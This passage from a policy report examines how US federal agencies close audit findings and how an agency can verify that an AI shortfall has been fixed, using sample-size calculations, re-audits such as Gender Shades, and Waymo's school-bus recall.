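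The IG had also recommended that the NRC record when staff first log in so that it could track their security training. The NRC replied that its technical teams were still working out a solution and expected to finish by the end of March. The IG kept the recommendation open, wrote that it would close it only after verifying that the NRC had a working solution, and asked for an update by July 31.

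The same week, the NRC's chief information officer suggested closing two of the three recommendations from the next year's audit (Flanders, 2025, *Performance Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Implementation*). Under this system, both stay open until the IG agrees to close them.

These files don't show how many false closures the rule prevented. By late January the IG had closed three of the four recommendations from the fiscal 2024 audit, but there is no earlier period for comparison and no retest of the closed items. Most of the evidence for the rule comes from the IRS, where managers closed their own fixes and auditors later found that as many as 43% of those they tested were incomplete. A review before closure would probably have caught some of these.

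The VA's inspector general has a similar rule, and its record shows the rule's limits. In *Statement of Inspector General Michael J. Missal* (2019), Missal told Congress that a recommendation closes only with the approval of the audit office that wrote it. His staff ask VA for a progress update every quarter. If the IG recommends training, VA has to produce a syllabus and a schedule showing that training is under way, not just promise to hold it.

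That evidence still doesn't show that staff have been trained. The VA IG allows closure once the work has "progressed enough to show recommendation implementation", and in March 2018 it closed a set of recommendations on the Veterans Crisis Line, a suicide prevention hotline, after accepting VA's plan for the last open one. If a new report repeats an unfinished recommendation, its staff close the old one and track the problem under the new one. An auditor counting closures would then count the unfinished work as fixed, and the problem's measured age would restart with the new report.

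Having an outside office decide when to close a recommendation doesn't make repairs faster, either. Missal's office aimed for recommendations that VA could carry out within a year, with rare exceptions. At the end of March 2019, 133 of VA's 536 open recommendations (25%) were more than a year old. An IG can keep the record accurate by refusing to close unfinished items, but the agency still has to fix them.

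### Limits on what can wait

Some programs let an organization operate with unfinished requirements, but restrict which ones and for how long. The Defense Department does this with contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information. Under its 2024 rule for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a company seeking the program's middle level must meet 110 security requirements. It can get a conditional certificate with a POAM for some of them if it passes three tests:

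- It scores at least 88 of 110 points, or 80%.
- Its unfinished items are worth one point each. Requirements count for one, three or five points, and the only heavier item a company can defer is encryption that works but lacks government validation.
- None of the unfinished items is on a short list of barred ones, which includes the system security plan, escorting visitors and controlling what the company posts publicly.

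The company then has 180 days to finish the remaining items, and an assessor has to check them. If an outside assessor did the first review, one also does the second. If the company misses the deadline, its conditional certificate expires.

FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has set a similar limit. FedRAMP (2026) announced in June that every certified service must follow its new rules for finding and fixing vulnerabilities by December 7, 2026. A service that isn't ready can keep its certificate until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan, but FedRAMP will tell every agency about the plan. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certificate.

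FedRAMP had planned a June 2027 deadline with a seven-month grace period. When CISA issued its new directive, FedRAMP moved the deadline up to December 2026 and cut the grace period to three months. It also requires companies to assume that attackers can automate an attack on any flaw unless they have evidence otherwise. But companies can avoid some full repairs by reducing the danger, for example by cutting a flawed machine off from the internet.

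Neither program has a public record of results yet. FedRAMP's deadline is days away, and the Pentagon began writing its requirement into contracts only in November 2025. The threat of revoking a certificate is credible in both programs because a company that loses its certificate loses business. The threat is less credible for a cloud service that many agencies depend on, since revoking its certificate would disrupt the government too. FedRAMP will have to decide whether to do that for the first time in March.

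The Pentagon's rule is easy to apply to AI. Suppose the hypothetical department with 90 high-impact AI uses followed it. A use that meets six of the seven minimum practices scores 86%, and one that meets five scores 71%, so only the 33 uses missing just one practice could pass. If the rule also barred deferring two practices, such as testing and the impact assessment, about nine of the 33 would fail. The other 24 could run for 180 days while staff added the missing practice. At four repairs a month, the department could fix all 24 in that time if it worked on nothing else.

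M-25-21 allows no such conditional period, and none of its exceptions comes with a date by which the missing practice must exist.

### Numeric targets

A target sets the share of repairs that an agency should finish on time. Auditors once recommended that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) close at least 80% of its POAMs within deadlines based on risk. That recommendation is now closed, but OPM still had overdue POAMs without new dates in fiscal 2025. OPM now tracks only significant findings, so its on-time share could rise without any extra repairs if the minor findings it dropped were late.

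Homeland Security set a goal of fixing 80% of the critical and high flaws its scanners found, but setting the goal wasn't enough to reach it. MeriTalk reported a result of 52% for fiscal 2018. The department lowered the goal to 70% for the next year, which was understandable because it was about to halve the deadline for critical flaws.

That 52% is far below GAO's 85% for critical flaws in the directive's third year, which overlaps with fiscal 2018. Deadlines may explain some of the difference, because the goal covered both critical and high flaws, but only critical flaws had a binding deadline until April 2019. If the two figures measure the same thing, agencies did much worse on high flaws, which had a target but no binding deadline. The figures may not be comparable, though, because MeriTalk describes the 52% once as a share of agencies and once as how often agencies were on time.

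### Scorecards and priority letters

Since 2015, Congress has graded agencies on how they carry out a law on buying and managing information technology, and on other IT topics. GAO testified that the scorecards have "served as effective oversight tools", according to GovForum's *Information Technology and Cybersecurity* (2026), which reposts GAO's summary. GAO also found that agencies had carried out about 77% of the roughly 5,300 recommendations on IT and cybersecurity made since 2010.

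The 77% figure isn't enough to establish that scorecards work. It includes five years before the first scorecard and recommendations too new for anyone to have finished, and there were no ungraded agencies to compare against. GAO is relying on its judgment, though that judgment is informed by decades of following these agencies.

Publicity can do harm if nobody checks what agencies publish. On a public OMB website, each agency's chief information officer rates the risk of its major IT projects. GAO warned in 2016 that ratings which leave out active risks are more likely to overstate a project's chance of success. The official who gives the rating often has a stake in the project, and a poor rating invites questions. The federal chief information officer is required to consult with the agency about any project rated high-risk for four quarters in a row. GAO found that this requirement was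 "not followed", so officials who honestly reported high risk faced embarrassment without getting the help that was supposed to follow.

Agencies fill in their AI inventories the same way, with no outside check on the answers and an even stronger incentive to look good.

Since 2019 Congress has also required agencies to explain in their yearly budget requests why any GAO or IG recommendation is still open after 12 months, and to give a timeline for any they agreed to carry out. This links overdue commitments to funding, as OMB had hoped to do with POAMs in 2001. Missal described the requirement when it was new, before any agency had complied with it.

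GAO takes a more private approach with its priority letters, which it sends each year to the heads of major agencies about the few open recommendations it considers most important. In January, for example, GAO reported that it had given priority to two of the 95 open recommendations for the State Department's chief information officer. Homeland Security carried out five of its 39 priority recommendations (13%) in 14 months, while the three IG lists with published counts had closure rates of 26% to 30% a year.

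That doesn't mean the letters slow agencies down. GAO chooses priority items from those still open, after agencies have closed the quick ones, and the important ones are often large. To find out whether a letter helps, GAO would have to compare priority items with non-priority items of the same age and difficulty at the same agency.

### Do deadlines reward the easy fixes?

Critics of deadlines argue that staff will rush through the easy fixes and file paperwork for the rest. Sistany makes a good case for the first part. Organizations weigh the cost of a repair against the severity of the flaw, so they make cheap repairs first. The remaining flaws tend to be in a system's basic design, where a mistake affects everything built on it and is therefore worth more to an attacker. He concedes that some cheap repairs also fix flaws that are very valuable to attackers.

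The federal numbers fit his account. In the second year of the 2015 directive, half of the critical flaws were fixed within six days, but the average was 18 days because a minority took far longer. CISA's catalog includes only flaws that have a fix. The results therefore show how quickly agencies apply a repair that somebody else designed, and are a poor guide to how quickly an agency could build an appeals process for an AI system.

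But easy fixes are still worth making. Weak passwords and a missing second login step, which let in the unskilled attacker GAO described, are among the easiest weaknesses to repair. The critics' complaint also applies more to an overall percentage than to a deadline. Suppose an office has 90 minor flaws and ten dangerous ones, and fixes only the minor ones on time. Its overall on-time rate is 90%, above an 80% target, but reporting each class separately would show a rate of 0% for dangerous flaws. CISA's new directive sorts flaws into such classes, and the three-day limit applies however hard the repair is. Agencies will miss some of those deadlines because some flaws require a redesign that takes longer than three days.

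Scanning works well against paper closure when a scanner can detect the weakness, because no document will make an unpatched server pass. It doesn't help with weaknesses that only a person can judge. For those, a short deadline without an outside check could make paper closure more common by giving staff a reason to close items before fixing them.

Sistany also describes a third way to meet a target, which is to scan fewer machines. The agency then finds fewer flaws, and the share it fixes goes up. He recommends publishing that share together with what the organization scanned and how, so that a drop in scanning is visible. He singles out CISA's new directive as an exception among security rules because the regulator has its own record of what agencies know. That record could still miss an internet address that an agency has forgotten, because CISA's scans and the quarterly attestations required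 by the directive both rely on the agencies' own lists.

### How the rules compare

The six rules below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that they led to more real fixes. Only the first two have evidence that would persuade a skeptic, and the evidence for the second is indirect. The order of the last four is a judgment. Future results from the Pentagon and FedRAMP could show that limits on deferral are among the most useful. M-25-21 doesn't fully include any of the six.

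| Rule | Best evidence | Main weakness | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short deadline set from outside and checked by scanning | On-time fixes of critical flaws rose from 58% to 87%; agencies were 56% to 63% more likely than other organizations to meet CISA's deadlines | No clean baseline; covers only flaws a scanner can see | In part: one outside deadline, no outside check |
| 2. Closure by someone other than the owner | Up to 43% of the tested fixes that the IRS closed itself were incomplete | Nobody has retested items closed under the rule at the NRC or VA | Lacks |
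| 3. Public scorecards | GAO's opinion that they are effective | No comparison; self-ratings can hide risk | In part: public inventories and waiver summaries, with no grades and no checking |
| 4. Limits on what can wait and for how long | Clear terms backed by loss of certification | Too new to have results | In part: waivers need yearly renewal, but neither they nor pilots have a final end date |
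| 5. GAO priority letters | Homeland Security carried out 5 of 39 items in 14 months | GAO picks items that are still open, so the rate can't show the letters' effect | Lacks |
| 6. Numeric targets | Homeland Security reached 52% against a goal of 80%, then lowered the goal | Easy fixes and a shorter list can both raise the score | Lacks |

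## How to check that an AI shortfall has been fixed

CISA can rescan a server to confirm that it was patched, but a person has to check most AI fixes. For example, someone has to file an appeal to find out whether an agency has added a missing appeals process, test a model that wrongly flagged too many people, or watch whether staff still use a tool for decisions nobody tested it on.

An AI fix can also stop working even if the agency changes nothing. A patched server usually stays patched until somebody changes it, but a company that runs a model and rents it to an agency can update, replace or retire the model on its own schedule.

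### A check for each practice

An inspector can read a document, watch a process or test the AI's outputs. Reading takes the least effort, and it suits the impact assessment, which is a document. Reading alone isn't enough for the other practices. IRS reviewers read documents for years and passed fixes that TIGTA later found incomplete.

| Minimum practice | Main check | How to do it |
|---|---|---|
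| Testing before deployment | Test outputs | Run the model on recent cases whose right answers staff have worked out separately, and compare the error rate with the one the agency reported |
| Impact assessment | Read a document | Confirm that the reviewer never worked on the AI, and compare the stated purpose with what staff now use it for |
| Monitoring | Watch the process | Slip some wrong outputs into the monitoring data and time how long staff take to notice |
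| Operator training | Watch the process | Give operators 20 outputs, five of them wrong, and count how many they catch |
| Human oversight and fail-safe | Watch the process | Trigger the fail-safe in a drill and time how long the AI takes to stop |
| Appeals | Watch the process | File a test appeal, time the answer, and find out whether the person who answered could have changed the decision |
| Feedback | Watch the process | Submit a comment, then ask who read it and what the agency has changed because of such comments |

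Staff will probably answer an appeal faster than usual if they know it's a test, so only their manager should know. One test isn't enough, because staff who ignore half of all appeals would still have a 50% chance of answering it. With five tests, the chance that they answer all of them falls to about 3%.

Human oversight can seem sound in written procedures and still fail in practice. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. An inspector who read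 Waymo's procedures would have learned that a person was available to help the car, but would have needed the record of the exchange to learn that the person gave the wrong answer.

### How many cases a test needs

An agency that wants to show its model gets fewer than 1% of cases wrong can test it on about 300 random cases. If the model gets them all right, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This is because, if the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting *n* random cases all right would be 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls just below 5% at 299 cases. Dividing 3 by the target error rate gives approximately the number of cases needed.

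One error raises the number of cases needed to 473, and two errors raise it to 628. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete the 300-case test without an error only 22% of the time. An agency that expects a few errors should plan for a larger test from the start.

Showing that a fix reduced the error rate takes more cases, because chance affects both the test before the fix and the test after it. For an error rate that falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of cases in each test is roughly

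7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 in the formula comes from accepting a 5% chance of seeing a change that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real one. For a fall from 8% to 4%, the formula gives about 550 cases in each test.

| What the agency wants to show | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 5%, with no errors in the test | 60 |
| Error rate below 1%, with no errors in the test | 300 |
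| Error rate below 0.1%, with no errors in the test | 3,000 |
| Error rate fell from 8% to 4% | 550 in each test |
| Error rate fell from 8% to 6% | 2,550 in each test |

With only 100 cases in each test, the agency would miss a real fall in the error rate from 8% to 4% nearly four times out of five. It needs fewer than 550 cases if it still has the old version and can run both versions on the same cases. For example, about 290 would be enough if the new version corrected 5% of cases and introduced errors in another 1%.

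The counts apply separately to each group whose error rate matters. If one claim in 20 arrives on paper, a random draw would need about 6,000 claims to include 300 paper ones. Testers should therefore draw paper claims separately.

The agency also has to choose its measure and pass mark before the test, because if it picks the measure after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that it passes. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because it wrongly labeled Black defendants as risky more often than white defendants. The developer used the same data to reply that, by a different measure, its scores were equally accurate for each group.

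### Why the cases must be new to the developer

A developer that sees the cases its model got wrong can correct those cases without fixing the cause. The model will then pass a retest on them but make the same kind of mistake on new ones. Retesting on new cases avoids this problem, and claims that arrive after the developer delivers its fix are safest because the developer can't have used them.

When agencies can't inspect a model, OMB's M-25-21 lets them query it themselves or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. An agency that sends its data can't use the same cases to check a later fix, because the vendor already has them. Querying is safer because the agency keeps the right answers to itself, though the vendor may still keep a copy of the questions.

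The old cases are still useful for checking whether a known failure has returned. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) found that people who audit AI wanted to repeat the same attack after a fix and compare the results. *RADE* (2026), a proposed method for managing AI systems, calls for testing every update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh one.

The best-known repeated audit of commercial AI used photographs that the companies hadn't received. In May 2017, *Gender Shades* tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. The researchers sent the companies the results in December and named them publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

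| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
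| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. Their error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors, fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of these women but made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that naming companies helped. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, and the named companies may already have been planning updates. The fix was also narrow. A later government study of 189 algorithms that check whether two photos show the same person found that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

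Someone other than the vendor should test whether an AI shortfall has been fixed. When IBM retested its software with its own version of the audit, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only answers the software was at least 99% confident about. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. An agency that let a vendor choose which answers to count could report a similar improvement without any change to the model.

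### Do repairs to AI hold?

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026. *EAIR* (2026) repaired five kinds of failure in a system of AI agents that do office work together, then tested each repair in 20 new runs. The targeted failure came back in 3 of the 100 runs, all with the same kind of failure. But new audits of those runs found 30 other problems, which a retest for only the original failures would have missed.

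Most of the repairs had no failures in 20 runs, but each one's true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The researchers had also chosen the pre-repair runs to include many known failures, so those earlier counts can't be used to measure how much the repairs reduced the failure rate.

Waymo's school bus recall is a larger test on public roads. The defect appeared with a software release in August 2025, after which cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on too early. Waymo validated a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, according to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that in December Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and declined requests to suspend service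 in Texas school districts.

Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place, but Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted five school bus safety violations after that letter. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. But in November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the work, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

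An NHTSA query isn't a finding, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The defective software was on the road for only about two months before the fix, so most incidents could fall after it even if they became much rarer. The fix may also have removed the original cause and left others. The January incident in Austin, for example, followed a remote worker's wrong answer. Waymo had good evidence that it had changed the software, but evidence that its cars now stop for school buses has to come from how they drive on the road.

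### Model updates

An update can change a model's behavior without changing its name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five companies decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests in total. Within a year, companies had retired or withdrawn three of the four models in the first test. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its preference for French names had disappeared. The overall pattern had changed by more than chance would explain, though no single change passed the strictest statistical test.

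Replacing a model didn't remove its bias toward founders from elite universities, which every model showed in every round of the main test. From one DeepSeek model to its successor, the gap in funding rates between elite and other founders rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only how much money funded founders received might have thought the successor was fixed, because the gap in those amounts fell from about 30,400 to 9,400 euros.

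The study measures how long a test result stays accurate, since nobody in it was trying to repair the bias. That still matters for a fix because an agency closes a shortfall based on a test result. Companies promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. In both cases where Facchini could compare the promise with what happened, the company promised six months and gave three. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October, Google began sending requests for one model to its successor and announced this in its changelog.

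Other studies also found that newer models are not reliably better. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of four families of downloadable models for truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8 points between generations, against about 2 expected from chance, and 19 of the 40 changes were for the worse. The models were small, and the researchers adapted four of their five tests, so the 8-point average may not apply to the large commercial models that agencies rent.

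*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) found that most of the biases it measured fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attempts to make models produce harmful answers succeeded more often against newer GPT and Claude models and less often against newer Pixtral and Qwen models. An agency therefore can't assume that a fix will last or improve in a model's next version.

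M-25-21 requires agencies to state in the impact assessment when they will reassess the AI after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as an update, or a change in how the agency uses the AI, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency often can't know whether an update did that until it retests the AI. A workable rule would therefore require a short retest after every change and a full one if the results have changed. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has less to test because it decides when the model changes.

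### One shortfall from start to finish

Suppose the benefits agency's independent reviewer finally examines the fraud model and notices that nobody tested it on paper claims. The agency takes 550 paper claims that caseworkers have confirmed are legitimate and finds that the model flags 44 of them (8%) as fraud. Its limit is 5%, the same as for online claims. It opens this record:

| Field | Entry |
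|---|---|
| Finding, May 4 | Nobody tested the model on paper claims before deployment; it wrongly flags 8% of legitimate ones |
| Root cause | Scanning software misreads handwritten dates |
| Owner | Head of claims processing |
| Interim limit on use | From May 5, staff screen all paper claims by hand; weekly logs must show that the model scored none |
| Due date | August 31 |
| Test, set on May 11 | 550 legitimate paper claims that arrive after the vendor delivers its fix; the model may wrongly flag at most 18 |
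| First retest, July 13 | The model gets all 44 old errors right but wrongly flags 31 of the 550 new claims (5.6%); failed |
| Second retest, August 24 | The model wrongly flags 14 of 550 new claims (2.5%); passed |
| Closure evidence | The claims, the model's answers, the caseworkers' answers and the model version |
| Independent check, August 28 | A reviewer from outside the program picks 50 of the claims, runs them again and signs |
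| Reopening rule | Retest after any change to the model, the scanner or the form, and every month even if nobody reports a change |

The limit of 18 errors is stricter than 5% of 550, about 27, because a model with a true error rate of exactly 5% could easily make only 24 or 25 errors by luck. It would make 18 or fewer less than 5% of the time.

The interim limit lets the agency keep using the model for online claims, provided the model meets all seven practices there. NHTSA's recall records contain real examples of interim limits. Waymo added weather restrictions and updated its maps while it developed a fix for cars that drove into standing water. When Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway, the company restricted freeway driving until it had a fix, according to a separate recall notice.

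The first retest had to use new claims because the vendor had fixed every error the agency told it about. If the agency had retested on the old claims, it would have closed the record in July. The agency should also run recent confirmed fraud cases through the old and new versions of the model. Otherwise, the vendor could pass by making the model flag fewer claims of every kind, and the agency would miss more fraud.

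Staff keep screening paper claims by hand until the reviewer signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes the same rule for AI research. An organization that fails an audit would stay under restrictions until its status is "Remediation Verified", even if the owner says the work is finished.

For the monthly retest, the agency runs the same 550 claims through the model and counts how many outcomes changed, a measure *RADE* recommends. Suppose the vendor updates the model, and it stops flagging the 14 claims it had wrongly flagged but wrongly flags 14 others. The error rate is still 2.5%, but 28 outcomes (5.1%) have changed, and 14 different people now face an investigation. The agency should reopen the old record to find out why, because starting a new one would restart the shortfall's age.

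Some change is normal, so the agency first has to measure how much the model varies on its own. Facchini found that one OpenAI model's bias grew by about half between the first and second halves of a single run. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes code from an AI model that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The company may have quietly changed something, or the model may have given a different answer by chance. Running the unchanged model several times before closure would give the agency a baseline for telling the two apart.

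### Checks that small uses can afford

Small programs can fairly object that these checks take too much staff time. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to decide each claim, the three tests of the fraud model would take about 410 hours, or ten weeks of one person's work. Some uses also have too few cases. A tool that ranks 40 grant applicants a year would take seven and a half years to reach 300 cases.

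But most of the checks don't need hundreds of cases. Filing a test appeal or running a fail-safe drill might take an afternoon. Tests of outputs can also stop early when a model is failing. In the first retest of the fraud model, the nineteenth error would have come after about 340 claims, and the agency could have skipped the other 210. M-25-21 says risk management should be proportionate to the anticipated risk, and it tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, where possible. If ten offices use the same tool for the same purpose, each could contribute 55 cases to one test.

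The checks should depend on how much harm a mistake could do:

| Possible harm | Example | Test of outputs | Test appeals | Who confirms the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or permanent | Reading breast scans | At least 300 new cases for each main group of patients, repeated after every model change | Five every six months | Somebody outside the agency |
| Serious but reversible | Flagging benefit claims as fraud | About 550 new cases before closure, then a fixed set every month | Five a year | A reviewer from another part of the agency |
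| Limited | Ranking 40 grant applications that staff also read in full | Compare the AI's ranking with the staff's once a year | One a year | A colleague from another office |

A tool used on few cases can still do severe harm. One that advises on parole for 40 prisoners a year has as few cases as the grant tool, but a mistake could keep somebody in prison. The agency couldn't test the tool well on its own cases, so it would need to pool them with other agencies' cases or have staff decide every case before they see the AI's answer. If it can't do either, it has no good evidence that the tool is safe to use. Parole officers make mistakes too, and the tool may make fewer. The agency can find out by giving the officers and the tool the same past cases, with the outcomes hidden.
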